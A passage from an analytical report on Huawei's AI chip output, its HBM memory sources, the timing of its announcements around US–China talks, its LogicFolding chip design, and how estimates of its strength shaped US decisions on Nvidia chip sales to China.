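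The range is wide because Huawei publishes neither its packaging losses nor its mix of models. If many of the 572,000 were 910Bs, SMIC needed to supply fewer dies. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues also mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but they could not verify it, and TSMC says the supply has stopped. At a 40% yield, even 1.3 million dies would take only about 2,300 wafers a month over a year and a half, which is not a large operation.

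Estimates of SMIC's capacity still differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis called an estimate of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 "conservative". But in February 2026, Nikkei's sources put the advanced output of all Chinese chipmakers at under 20,000 wafers, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The estimates may use different definitions of advanced chips, or one may be based on installed machines and the other on finished wafers.

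Later reports fit the lower estimate better. SemiAnalysis had expected that by the end of 2025 SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than their design. In August, Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reported that SMIC was the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7nm-class processors and could not fully meet demand. The shortage may be worse for Huawei's competitors than for Huawei. Moolenaar's letter cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity and putting Huawei's orders first.

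SMIC's record sales are little guide to Ascend because they cover everything the company makes. Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Global Times article *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the previous quarter's growth mostly to AI data-centre components such as power-management chips, not to the main processors.

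### Who makes the memory?

Huawei responded to the memory shortage by designing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025 it announced a roadmap of AI chips that use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The 950PR uses a type called HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses a faster one called HiZQ 2.0. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that a year later, Huawei had still not explained where or how either type was made.

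Huawei owns no memory factory, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024 but has no confirmed production. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company reportedly backed by Huawei, is building a factory for an older generation of memory, and the analyst Jim Handy doubts it could make HBM.

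The 950PR also has slower memory than the older 910C. It transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, according to the Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), while TechNode gives 3.2 terabytes a second for the 910C. Huawei could therefore have raised its output in 2026 partly by accepting slower memory that is easier to obtain. The 950DT's memory is faster, at 4 terabytes a second, but Huawei planned that chip for the last quarter of the year, so it can't explain the shipments up to June.

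The preliminary programme for ISSCC, an engineering conference, in 2027 lists a more ambitious Huawei memory design with a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice as wide as in the current HBM4 standard. Huawei bonds whole wafers directly to each other instead of running vertical wires through the stacked layers. According to the Russian article, the alignment has to be very precise, which could reduce yields and raise costs.

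CXMT is ahead of other Chinese producers but behind the schedule SemiAnalysis expected. At the end of October 2026, two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, a newer type than the memory in the 910C, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The report, carried by The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, adds that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months and that its chips performed more like the previous generation. CXMT therefore seems unlikely to have made close to 2 million stacks in 2026. *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post, says that Morgan Stanley's analysts reported mass production since November at a yield of about 40%. That would be a quick improvement, but this second-hand account is weak evidence for it, and production that began in November would add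 little to the year's total.

SemiAnalysis thus expected too much Chinese HBM in 2026 and too few Ascend chips. Huawei must have had other memory, and the likely sources are leftover Korean stock, its own HiBL and the grey market. The Standard's sources said in September that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on grey-market HBM at several times the normal price. Huawei's prices rose too, even for older products. The 910C went from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, although customers would normally expect a discount on a chip that Huawei was replacing. The 950PR went from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000.

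Foreign memory may remain important in 2027. Huawei's roadmap has the next generation, the Ascend 960, using Huawei's own HBM. But *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) describes a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers that one version, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. Both Korean companies say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. A broker in Shenzhen said that one HBM3E stack cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Eight stacks at that price would cost $32,000, not far below the roughly $37,000 Huawei was asking in September for a complete 950DT card. TechRadar, quoted by Stan, objected that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, so it can't be used to estimate how many Ascend chips contain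 foreign memory.

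## Were Huawei's later announcements timed for US–China talks?

American and Chinese officials met so often in 2025 and 2026 that commentators could link almost any Huawei announcement to a meeting. Trump and Xi alone planned four meetings for 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September, at an Asia-Pacific summit in China in November and at the G20 in Miami in December. About 86 days of the year, nearly a quarter, fall during one of those meetings or within ten days of it. An announcement a week before a summit is therefore not very surprising, and it matters more who set the date of the announcement and when they set it.

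### Ren Zhengfei plays Huawei down

On 10 June 2025 People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, published a front-page interview with Huawei's founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei. American and Chinese officials were about to start a second day of trade talks in London, with US technology restrictions among the topics, according to *Huawei CEO Says Chips Lag Nvidia's but Touts Workarounds*. Asked about the American crackdown on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, Ren said the United States "has exaggerated Huawei's achievements" and that the company's single chips still lagged by a generation, Tom's Hardware reports.

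Huawei had a reason to look weak. The Sun Malaysia notes that the month before, Washington had warned companies that using Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. The stronger those chips seemed, the better the case for enforcing the warning. But Ren also said there was "no need to worry about the chip problem", because Huawei could link many chips together to make up for each one's weakness. An American official who believed both statements would have concluded that Huawei was behind and that the controls would not stop it. The two statements suit Chinese readers at least as well, since they lower expectations while offering reassurance.

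Ren's description of Huawei as "a generation" behind made the company sound weaker than its reputation suggested, but it was fair, or even a little generous. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that the average Huawei AI chip has about 59% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model that Nvidia has since replaced. Two days after the interview, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for restraining Huawei, gave Congress his estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips. That week, he and Huawei's founder both described the company as weaker than many people thought.

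The newspaper, not Ren, controlled the publication date. In ChinaTalk's translation, the reporters write that they met him "recently" at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, so the interview did not have to run that day. State media also wanted foreigners to read it, and Global Times released an English version on the day of publication through PR Newswire, a press-release service, under the title *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025). An arm of the Chinese state therefore chose this date, whereas nobody has shown that the state chose the date for the Mate 60 Pro. Whether the London talks influenced the choice is unknown. The only evidence is that the dates coincided, and the newspaper could have put the interview on its front page simply because Ren rarely gives them.

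### Two September conferences

Huawei holds a conference in Shanghai every September. At the 2025 event, on 18 September, it announced a three-year plan for its AI chips, with the Ascend 950 family in 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. Each generation would have twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times. American and Chinese negotiators had met in Madrid earlier that week, and Trump and Xi spoke by phone the day after the announcement.

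The plan had an obvious commercial use, because data centres take years to plan and customers who might build one around Ascend need to know what Huawei will sell next. The plan was also an odd way to impress Washington, because it showed that the first 950 chips would have less processing power than the 910C already on sale.

At the next conference, on 17 September 2026, Huawei introduced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, a system that links many AI chips, and said the Ascend 970 and 980 would follow in 2028 and 2029. Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington a week later. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, said the timing "underscores Beijing's confidence and ambition in technology and innovation", according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies as Chinese firm steps up the AI* (2026).

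Chen was describing the impression the launch gave, and did not claim that Huawei had chosen the date because of the summit. The dates give little reason to think it did. The launch fell on Thursday 17 September 2026, exactly 52 weeks after the 2025 announcement. Trump did not invite Xi for 24 September until May. Even if Huawei set its date after that, it launched on the same Thursday of September as the year before.

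Huawei also announced less than the word "launch" suggests. The Straits Times reported that the Ascend 960 chips would go on sale in 2027, and the 970 had been on the roadmap for a year, so the main addition was the 980. Chen thought American anxiety would grow because Huawei had "achieved this upgrade in just a year", but customers could not yet buy the upgrade. At the same conference, Eric Xu admitted to a chip shortage, which someone trying to convince Washington that the controls had failed would be unlikely to admit.

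### A symposium and two phones

On 25 May 2026, ten days after Trump left Beijing, He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, proposed what she called the Tau scaling law at a symposium in Shanghai run by the IEEE, an international association of engineers. In June 2025, the IEEE Circuits and Systems Society's *Call for Papers* (2025) had already given the symposium's location and dates, 24 to 27 May 2026. The White House announced the dates of Trump's visit nine months later. Trump had planned to go in early April, but the two governments postponed the trip because of the war in Iran. If he had gone in April, the speech would have come about seven weeks after the visit, and probably few people would have connected them.

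Huawei did decide what He would announce. But if the company had wanted to influence the talks in Beijing, announcing the law before them would have made more sense.

The autumn phones resemble the 2023 case more closely, because Huawei could choose when to launch them. On 7 September it presented the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three, with a new processor called the Kirin 9050 Pro. The summit was 17 days away, but Apple also announced its first folding phone within a few days, as Huawei must have expected. According to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Huawei had last introduced a new Kirin at a flagship launch six years earlier. In 2023 it had left it to a foreign laboratory to identify the processor. By 2026 Washington knew who made Huawei's chips and had already acted against the factory, so Huawei had less to lose by talking about them, though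 it still did not name the manufacturer.

*Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026), published on 15 September, reports a claim that sounds aimed at Washington. Huawei had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019, and the new claim has little bearing on the controls on chipmaking machines.

Huawei launched its main phone, the Mate 90, on 1 October, a week after the Washington meeting. This time it departed from its recent schedule, since the Mate 80 had come out in November. But 1 October begins a national holiday, and launching earlier also let the phone compete with Apple's new models sooner. If Huawei had wanted to embarrass anyone at the summit, it could have launched it a week or two earlier.

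### Comparing the dates

| Announcement | Date | Nearest US–China event | How the date came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro goes on sale | 29 August 2023 | During Raimondo's visit | Huawei chose it, about two weeks before the expected launch |
| Ren's interview | 10 June 2025 | Second day of the London talks | People's Daily chose it |
| Ascend roadmap | 18 September 2025 | One day before a Trump–Xi phone call | Annual conference |
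| Tau scaling law | 25 May 2026 | Ten days after Trump left Beijing | The IEEE had set it by June 2025 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 7 September 2026 | 17 days before the Washington meeting | Huawei chose it, days before Apple's folding phone |
| Atlas 960 | 17 September 2026 | Seven days before the Washington meeting | Annual conference |
| Mate 90 | 1 October 2026 | Seven days after the Washington meeting | Huawei chose it, at the start of a holiday |

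Huawei would have held a conference in mid-September, and the engineers would have met in late May, whatever Trump and Xi were doing. In the calculation used for the Mate 60 Pro, the chance of a match by luck is therefore close to 100%, so these dates barely change the probability that Huawei timed the announcements.

August 2023 remains the strongest case, because Huawei broke with its usual practice to sell the phone during Raimondo's visit. Ren's interview is the second strongest, since People's Daily could have printed it on another day. The list also makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because commentators remember the announcements that fell near talks and nobody has compiled the ones that didn't.

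### What the Tau scaling law claims

In the Tau speech, the speaker proposed measuring chip progress by time, meaning how long a signal takes to get through a transistor, a chip or a whole computing system. For decades chipmakers have improved their products mainly by shrinking transistors, so that the number on a chip doubles about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Huawei has no EUV machines, so it cannot shrink transistors as fast as its competitors.

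Engineers call this delay τ (tau). For a wire, it is roughly the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, which is the amount of charge the wire must take on before the signal registers at the other end. Both are proportional to the wire's length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. Halving the length of a plain wire cuts its delay to a quarter. The reduction is smaller on a real chip because designers already break up long wires with amplifiers, though these use power and take up space.

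Huawei's LogicFolding method shortens the wires by splitting a block of circuitry between two dies and bonding them face to face. A signal can then cross a very short vertical connection to the other die instead of travelling sideways across one. Huawei said that neighbouring connections are 1.5 micrometres apart and that there are about 50 million of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The two figures are consistent, since a grid with that spacing has room for about 54 million connections on a die of 120 square millimetres. Only 10% to 15% of the connections carry signals.

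In its statement about the speech, Huawei (2026) said that the Kirin chips due that autumn would be the first to use LogicFolding. It expected its high-end chips to have a transistor density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes" by 2031. He Tingbo also gave a nearer-term figure in a passage quoted by All About Industries. She said that Huawei had taken three years to go from 126 million to 155 million transistors per square millimetre, and that LogicFolding would take it to 238 million in a single step, an increase of about 54%.

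Huawei also says in its statement that it has designed and mass-produced 381 chips "based on" the law over the past six years. But Huawei published the law only in 2026, and none of the chips it had sold by then used LogicFolding. The 381 chips may well reflect years of work on reducing delays, but they are not evidence for the new technique.

In the speech, He Tingbo was more candid about the effect of the controls than most coverage suggested. She said Huawei's chips had entered a "saturation stage" after the Kirin 9030 Pro in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore's Law in Chip Industry*. She called the new methods "fairly good solutions" under the restrictions and expected them to keep Huawei competitive for ten years.

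Journalists claimed more than Huawei had. A Bloomberg report, published by Fortune as *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), stated that Huawei "will start making 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031", but Huawei had promised only an equivalent density, by its own measure. The Chinese technology site Huxiu said in a headline that Huawei had overthrown Moore's law. Shares in SMIC rose more than 18%, and shares in Hua Hong rose by the daily limit of 20%.

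Phone buyers have no use for a density target five years away, so the speech had some other audience, possibly Washington. In TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, Dan Hutcheson noted that the speech was in English and interpreted it as an open challenge to the West. But English is normal at an international engineering conference, and investors, recruits and Chinese officials could all reward an ambitious plan sooner than Washington could.

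### Two floors, one plot of land

The most useful objection, reported in Zafar's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law*, came from Ian Cutress, a semiconductor analyst who compared the folded chip to a house. If the owner of a three-bedroom bungalow adds a second floor with three more bedrooms, a town planner would say that density had increased, because the house has more bedrooms on the same land. A builder would say that it had not, because the floor space had grown too. Cutress argued that chipmakers have traditionally measured density as the builder does, but that Huawei uses the planner's measure.

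Other companies' figures would also rise if they counted stacked layers together. STEEL Team and colleagues charted Huawei's plan on a common scale and found that it reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. By the same method, AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with one layer on TSMC's 2nm process and another on its 3nm process, already reaches 460 million in 2026. The "1.4nm equivalent" therefore compares a future stack from Huawei with a single layer from its competitors, who can also stack. STEEL Team and colleagues think even 295 million would require a third layer, some use of EUV or a big improvement in what SMIC can do with DUV.

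Other critics argued that the idea was old. Hutcheson wrote that Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging", and that engineers had discussed stacking logic for five decades but made little use of it because of cost and heat. Heat escapes less easily from the lower die in a stack. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) gives the example of Lakefield, a stacked Intel processor that appeared in only two consumer products before Intel dropped it.

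Nvidia's Jensen Huang called LogicFolding a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, because Taiwan had worked on similar methods for years. Nvidia usually stresses Huawei's strength when it argues against export controls, so Huang is more credible when he plays down the threat, though he also has investors to reassure. He Hui of the research firm Omdia sounded more neutral than critical, describing a shift from smaller transistors to "efficiency scaling at the system level".

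Cutress did accept that a spacing below 2 micrometres between connections, used to join logic to logic, would be new. It would put Huawei well ahead, since AMD and TSMC first sold chips with connections 9 micrometres apart and TSMC plans to reach 4.5 micrometres in 2029. He had doubts about production, though, saying that a laboratory can make one such chip but that making ten million in a factory is much harder.

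### The chip that shipped

Huawei met its deadline. The Mate XT 2 went on sale on 12 September 2026 for 19,999 yuan ($2,980), according to TechNode (2026), and the Kirin 9050 Pro also appeared in the most expensive versions of the Mate 90. At the launch, Huawei repeated the figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre and claimed that the processor's fastest core was 24% quicker than the previous one.

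Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, had a laboratory cut open the Kirin 9050 Pro and found two dies bonded face to face, copper to copper, as Huawei had described. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die was made with SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one with the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis had not published their own analyses by October.

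The teardown partly supports the claim. Most of the main blocks span both dies, with the calculating circuits on top and their caches (small, fast memories) directly underneath. The lower die is mostly cache and connections to the rest of the phone. So this first chip is closer to logic stacked on memory, which AMD has sold since 2021, than "logic on logic" implies, although Huawei's connections are much denser than AMD's.

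The die measurements also allow an estimate of total transistor counts, which density alone doesn't show. Each die measures about 120.65 square millimetres, according to IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. At 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, the chip has about 28.7 billion. The Kirin 9030 Pro, at 155 million over roughly 140 square millimetres, has about 21.7 billion.

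| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | about 121 mm² | −14% |
| Silicon used | about 140 mm² | about 241 mm² | +72% |
| Transistors, from Huawei's densities | 21.7 billion | 28.7 billion | +32% |
| Millions per mm² of footprint | 155 | 238 | +54% |
| Millions per mm² of silicon | 155 | 119 | −23% |

Huawei's density figure can therefore be accurate even though each square millimetre of silicon holds fewer transistors than before. This may be partly because the lower die uses an older process and loses about 8% of its usable area to vertical connections. Both of Huawei's starting figures also look high compared with outside measurements. STEEL Team and colleagues put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, though the methods probably differ.

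In a paper about the chip, Huawei reported that its new AI unit used 66% less power than the old one for the same performance and ran at a 63% lower frequency. But the new unit also takes up 2.5 times the area. If output grows with size, it could do the same work at 40% of the old speed, which would account for nearly all of the drop in frequency. Much of the power saving could therefore come from using more silicon rather than from shorter wires. The same may be true of the graphics unit, which used 58% less power but has twice as many computing units as before.

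The chip still improved the phone. Bernstein analysts, cited by IT之家, estimated that it had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to about three. Qualcomm has also agreed to pay for Huawei patents, and Bloomberg reported that some of them cover LogicFolding. A competitor's payment for the technique would be better evidence of its value than a keynote speech. But neither company has named the patents, and the agreement covers many other technologies and still needs regulators' approval.

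State media exaggerated the achievement further. In the Global Times article *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones with flagship Tau chips*, Chu (2026) wrote that every Mate 90 had a chip based on the Tau scaling law. The cheapest model's chip is called the Kirin 9030, the name of a chip that Huawei introduced in 2025 and that does not use LogicFolding.

Huawei may have kept the new processor for its most expensive phones because it cannot make enough. IT之家 suggests that few of the finished stacks work. Even with a perfect yield, the design needs more wafers because each processor uses two dies. A 300mm wafer holds about 525 new dies, enough for 262 processors, compared with about 450 old single-die processors. Only the upper die needs N+3, SMIC's newest process, so each N+3 wafer now supplies about 17% more processors than before. The lower dies take up N+2 wafers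 that SMIC could use for other Huawei chips.

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's phone business, acknowledged the shortage on 29 September, five days after the Washington meeting. "Advanced semiconductor capacity remains very limited in China," he told reporters, and Ascend draws on the same supply, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design to offset* (2026). But he said Huawei would put LogicFolding into more of its phones, which will use even more wafers.

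## How did estimates of Huawei's strength shape decisions on Nvidia sales to China?

In 2023 and 2024, Americans cited Huawei's products mostly in debates about controls on Chinese chip factories. From 2025, they also cited them in debates about whether Nvidia should sell AI chips to China, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Two arguments from the same chips

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the controls were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. In 2025 he said Huawei's technology was "probably comparable to an H200" and its CloudMatrix system was larger than Nvidia's latest, according to TechInsights' *Huawei's CloudMatrix AI Supercomputer*. The H200 was the top chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell, so this comparison is consistent with his remark that June, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia was "a generation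 ahead". It is harder to reconcile with his claim, reported in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same case inside the government. In June 2025 he estimated that Huawei was at most two years behind the best American chip designs. On 18 September, the day Huawei published its Ascend roadmap, he wrote that "China is not desperate for our chips", according to a report carried by Webull. He cited an order from Beijing to stop buying certain Nvidia processors and Huawei's announcement, which came well before any of the new chips went on sale.

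Nvidia had an obvious interest in the argument because it wanted to sell the chips, but others without that interest made it too. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off American chips would push China to develop its own more effectively, a version of the argument that doesn't depend on Huawei already being strong.

On the other side, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that Huawei was falling further behind and was "evidence that the controls are working". McGuire had worked on technology and national security for President Biden's National Security Council, so he was defending his former administration's policy. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, agreed. Because he was opposing a decision by a president of his own party, he presented the controls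 as Trump's own achievement.

The case for selling Nvidia chips to China depends on the sales adding little to Chinese computing power and on Nvidia winning back many customers, which are hard to combine. The sales would add little if Huawei could already supply China with chips as good as Nvidia's, but then Nvidia would struggle to win customers back. To win many, Nvidia would need chips that were better or easier to get. The case is strongest if Huawei is good enough to become a serious competitor but can't yet meet demand. But while Huawei sells everything it can make, each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power and takes no sale from Huawei. The benefit to the United States would have to come later, from Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's software.

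### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that on 15 July the White House said it would grant licences after all.

Huawei's strength was a good argument for allowing the H20. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* cites an estimate by Bernstein analysts that even Huawei's older 910B had more than twice the H20's processing performance. A ban on the H20 therefore denied China little that it couldn't get from Huawei, at least chip for chip. The ban had a greater effect on running finished AI models, where, as McGuire notes, memory speed often matters more than processing power.

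But Huawei was already selling the 910B when Trump imposed the ban. Its chips changed very little between April and July, so they can't explain both the ban and its reversal. Washington hadn't just learned about CloudMatrix either, since Patel and colleagues had described it in detail on 16 April. Huawei's strength may have made the reversal easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that a new disclosure caused it.

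Washington had just allowed Chinese companies to buy the H20, but in August Beijing urged them to avoid it, particularly for government work. In September Beijing issued the order that Sacks cited.

### The H200 approval

Trump next considered letting Nvidia sell a reduced version of a Blackwell chip, but backed away. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the limit in the export rules.

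The next day, Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) described the decision, citing one unnamed person familiar with it. Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market and overwhelming Huawei. They had concluded that CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system built from Blackwell chips, and that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. By this account, the H200 therefore carried a lower security risk, and keeping newer chips for American customers would preserve an 18-month lead.

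Bloomberg's account came from one source, who was explaining a decision Trump had already announced, but other outlets soon made it sound better established. Axios attributed it to "sources" and elsewhere stated as fact that US officials now believed Huawei's systems could rival Nvidia's.

### One CloudMatrix against one NVL72

The officials were right about CloudMatrix in a narrow sense. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's system beat Nvidia's on computing power and memory but used far more chips and electricity.

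| | CloudMatrix 384 compared with one NVL72 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 against 72, or 5.3 times as many |
| Computing power | about 1.6 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Electricity | 4.1 times |
| Computing power per chip | about 31% |

Patel and colleagues describe CloudMatrix's computing power as "almost double" Nvidia's, but the lower figure in the table follows from their electricity numbers. CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's system and uses 2.5 times as much for each unit of computing, so it has about 1.6 times the computing power (4.1 ÷ 2.5).

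Comparisons between systems can mislead because a company can put as many chips in a system as it likes. Two NVL72s have more computing power than one CloudMatrix and use less than half the electricity. Getting 384 chips to work together was difficult, and Patel and colleagues thought Huawei was arguably a generation ahead in this respect. But they also argued that China had plenty of electricity and was limited mainly by its supply of chips. A design that needs five times as many chips therefore helps China little, and the number of chips is the most important line in the table.

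The comparison also involved the wrong Nvidia product, since Trump was deciding whether to sell the H200. US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists scores of 12,032 for the 910C and 15,840 for the H200, so on paper the 910C has 76% of the H200's processing power. The South China Morning Post reports a slightly higher figure for the 910C from Bernstein, 12,800. The two 910C scores imply that a CloudMatrix has 289 or 307 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second), close to the 300 that Patel and colleagues report.

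The gap is probably wider in use. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which has about the same processing power as the H200 but slower memory. At one point McGuire misstates this as the H100 being 60% better, when it would be 67% better. Huang's assessment, "probably comparable to an H200", was therefore generous to Huawei but not absurd. A Chinese company that received H200s could also link them together, and 384 of them would have about a third more processing power on paper than a CloudMatrix.

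### Could Huawei make "a few million"?

The production forecast was much less well supported than the performance comparison. If "a few million" means at least two million, the forecast was at least ten times the 200,000 Ascend chips that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had estimated for 2025 six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared the new figure with Bloomberg's own September report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

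Two million 910Cs would need four million working dies. At a 40% yield, and before packaging losses, SMIC would need about 10,400 wafers a month to make them, roughly half the lowest estimate of its advanced capacity. This was possible, but it would have left less capacity for Huawei's phone chips.

Memory was the bigger obstacle. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so two million would need 16 million stacks. China seems to have had at most about 3.2 million foreign stacks left at the end of 2025. Adding the 2 million that SemiAnalysis hoped CXMT would make in 2026 gives 5.2 million, enough for 650,000 910Cs. That is close to Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 and far below a few million. Smuggled memory could have raised the total, but almost certainly not by the roughly 11 million stacks still needed.

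The official forecast of "a few million" chips may have come from mistaking dies for finished chips. Bloomberg's September report gave a figure of 1.6 million dies, which an official could have read as chips and rounded up. Nobody has confirmed this, and the source may have been speaking loosely.

Huawei is behind the forecast so far. IDC counts 572,000 Huawei AI chips of all models shipped in the first half of 2026. To reach two million, Huawei would need to ship two and a half times as many in the second half, and even then the total would include chips other than the 910C. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips for the year and puts them at less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce. That comparison leaves out Huawei's older models, so it understates the company's total.

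Within six months, the US government greatly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025 and, it seems, greatly overestimated the number for 2026. The low estimate supported Kessler's claim that the controls were working, and the high one supported a decision to relax them.

### Total computing power

McGuire answered the White House by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Their total computing power would equal about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would fall even as Huawei made more chips, because Nvidia was increasing both its output and the performance of each chip.

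McGuire thought 800,000 was an extremely generous figure and described it as double the highest public estimate. But two published estimates were already about that high, and IDC's later count matched them. His conclusion still held because he had used the high number in his calculation. A rough check gives a similar answer. If each 910C has a third of a Blackwell's performance, as Patel and colleagues found, 800,000 of them equal about 267,000 Blackwells. McGuire assumed Nvidia made 3.6 million Blackwells that year, so Huawei's share is about 7%, or slightly less if Nvidia's older chips are included.

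McGuire writes that by 2027 Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its larger SuperPods, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable systems. This comparison is as misleading as the White House's, because a SuperPod holds 8,192 chips and Nvidia's NVL72 holds only 72. McGuire's totals avoid the problems of both counting systems, which makes Huawei look weak, and comparing single systems, which makes it look strong.

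Huawei's small share of the world's computing power also made the H200 more valuable to China. On paper, about 620,000 H200s match the processing power of all 812,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025, even if all of them were 910Cs. McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

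### Moolenaar's letter

On 12 December 2025 Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and quoted both judgements in Bloomberg's report. He accepted that CloudMatrix outperformed the NVL72, but said it used more than five times as many chips to do so and that total computing power mattered more (House Select Committee on China).

That much of the letter is sound, but Moolenaar also claimed that Huawei had announced a 910D in July, which would be less capable than the 910C and made by SMIC on an older process. He called this a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not match the 910C. His only source was an article on AInvest, a website for investors. McGuire made nearly the same argument using Huawei's own roadmap, which listed weaker Ascend 950 chips and which Moolenaar could have cited instead. The roadmap doesn't support his claim about an older process, though, and Huawei's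 next chip, the 950PR, turned out to use SMIC's newer N+3 process.

He also cited a poor source for his claim that Huawei had been "quick to argue" that the 910C was a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips. His footnote cites a Reuters report of Ren Zhengfei's interview in People's Daily, in which Ren mostly played down Huawei's chips.

Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the H200 decision. The rule implementing the decision took effect that day.

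### Did the estimates change the decision?

The only direct evidence that estimates of Huawei's strength shaped these decisions comes from Bloomberg's source. According to this person, officials debated for weeks and weighed the views of people who wanted stricter controls. An assessment that Huawei was nearly equal to Nvidia could have helped opponents of stricter controls win, or helped Trump settle on the H200 instead of a weaker chip.

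The assessment seems to have served mainly to justify a decision that people already wanted. Sacks had been making the argument since June, before anyone spoke of "a few million" chips. Huang had lobbied for months and had met Trump privately a few days before the announcement. The approval also followed a summit with Xi and months of trade negotiations, and the US government would receive a quarter of the proceeds.

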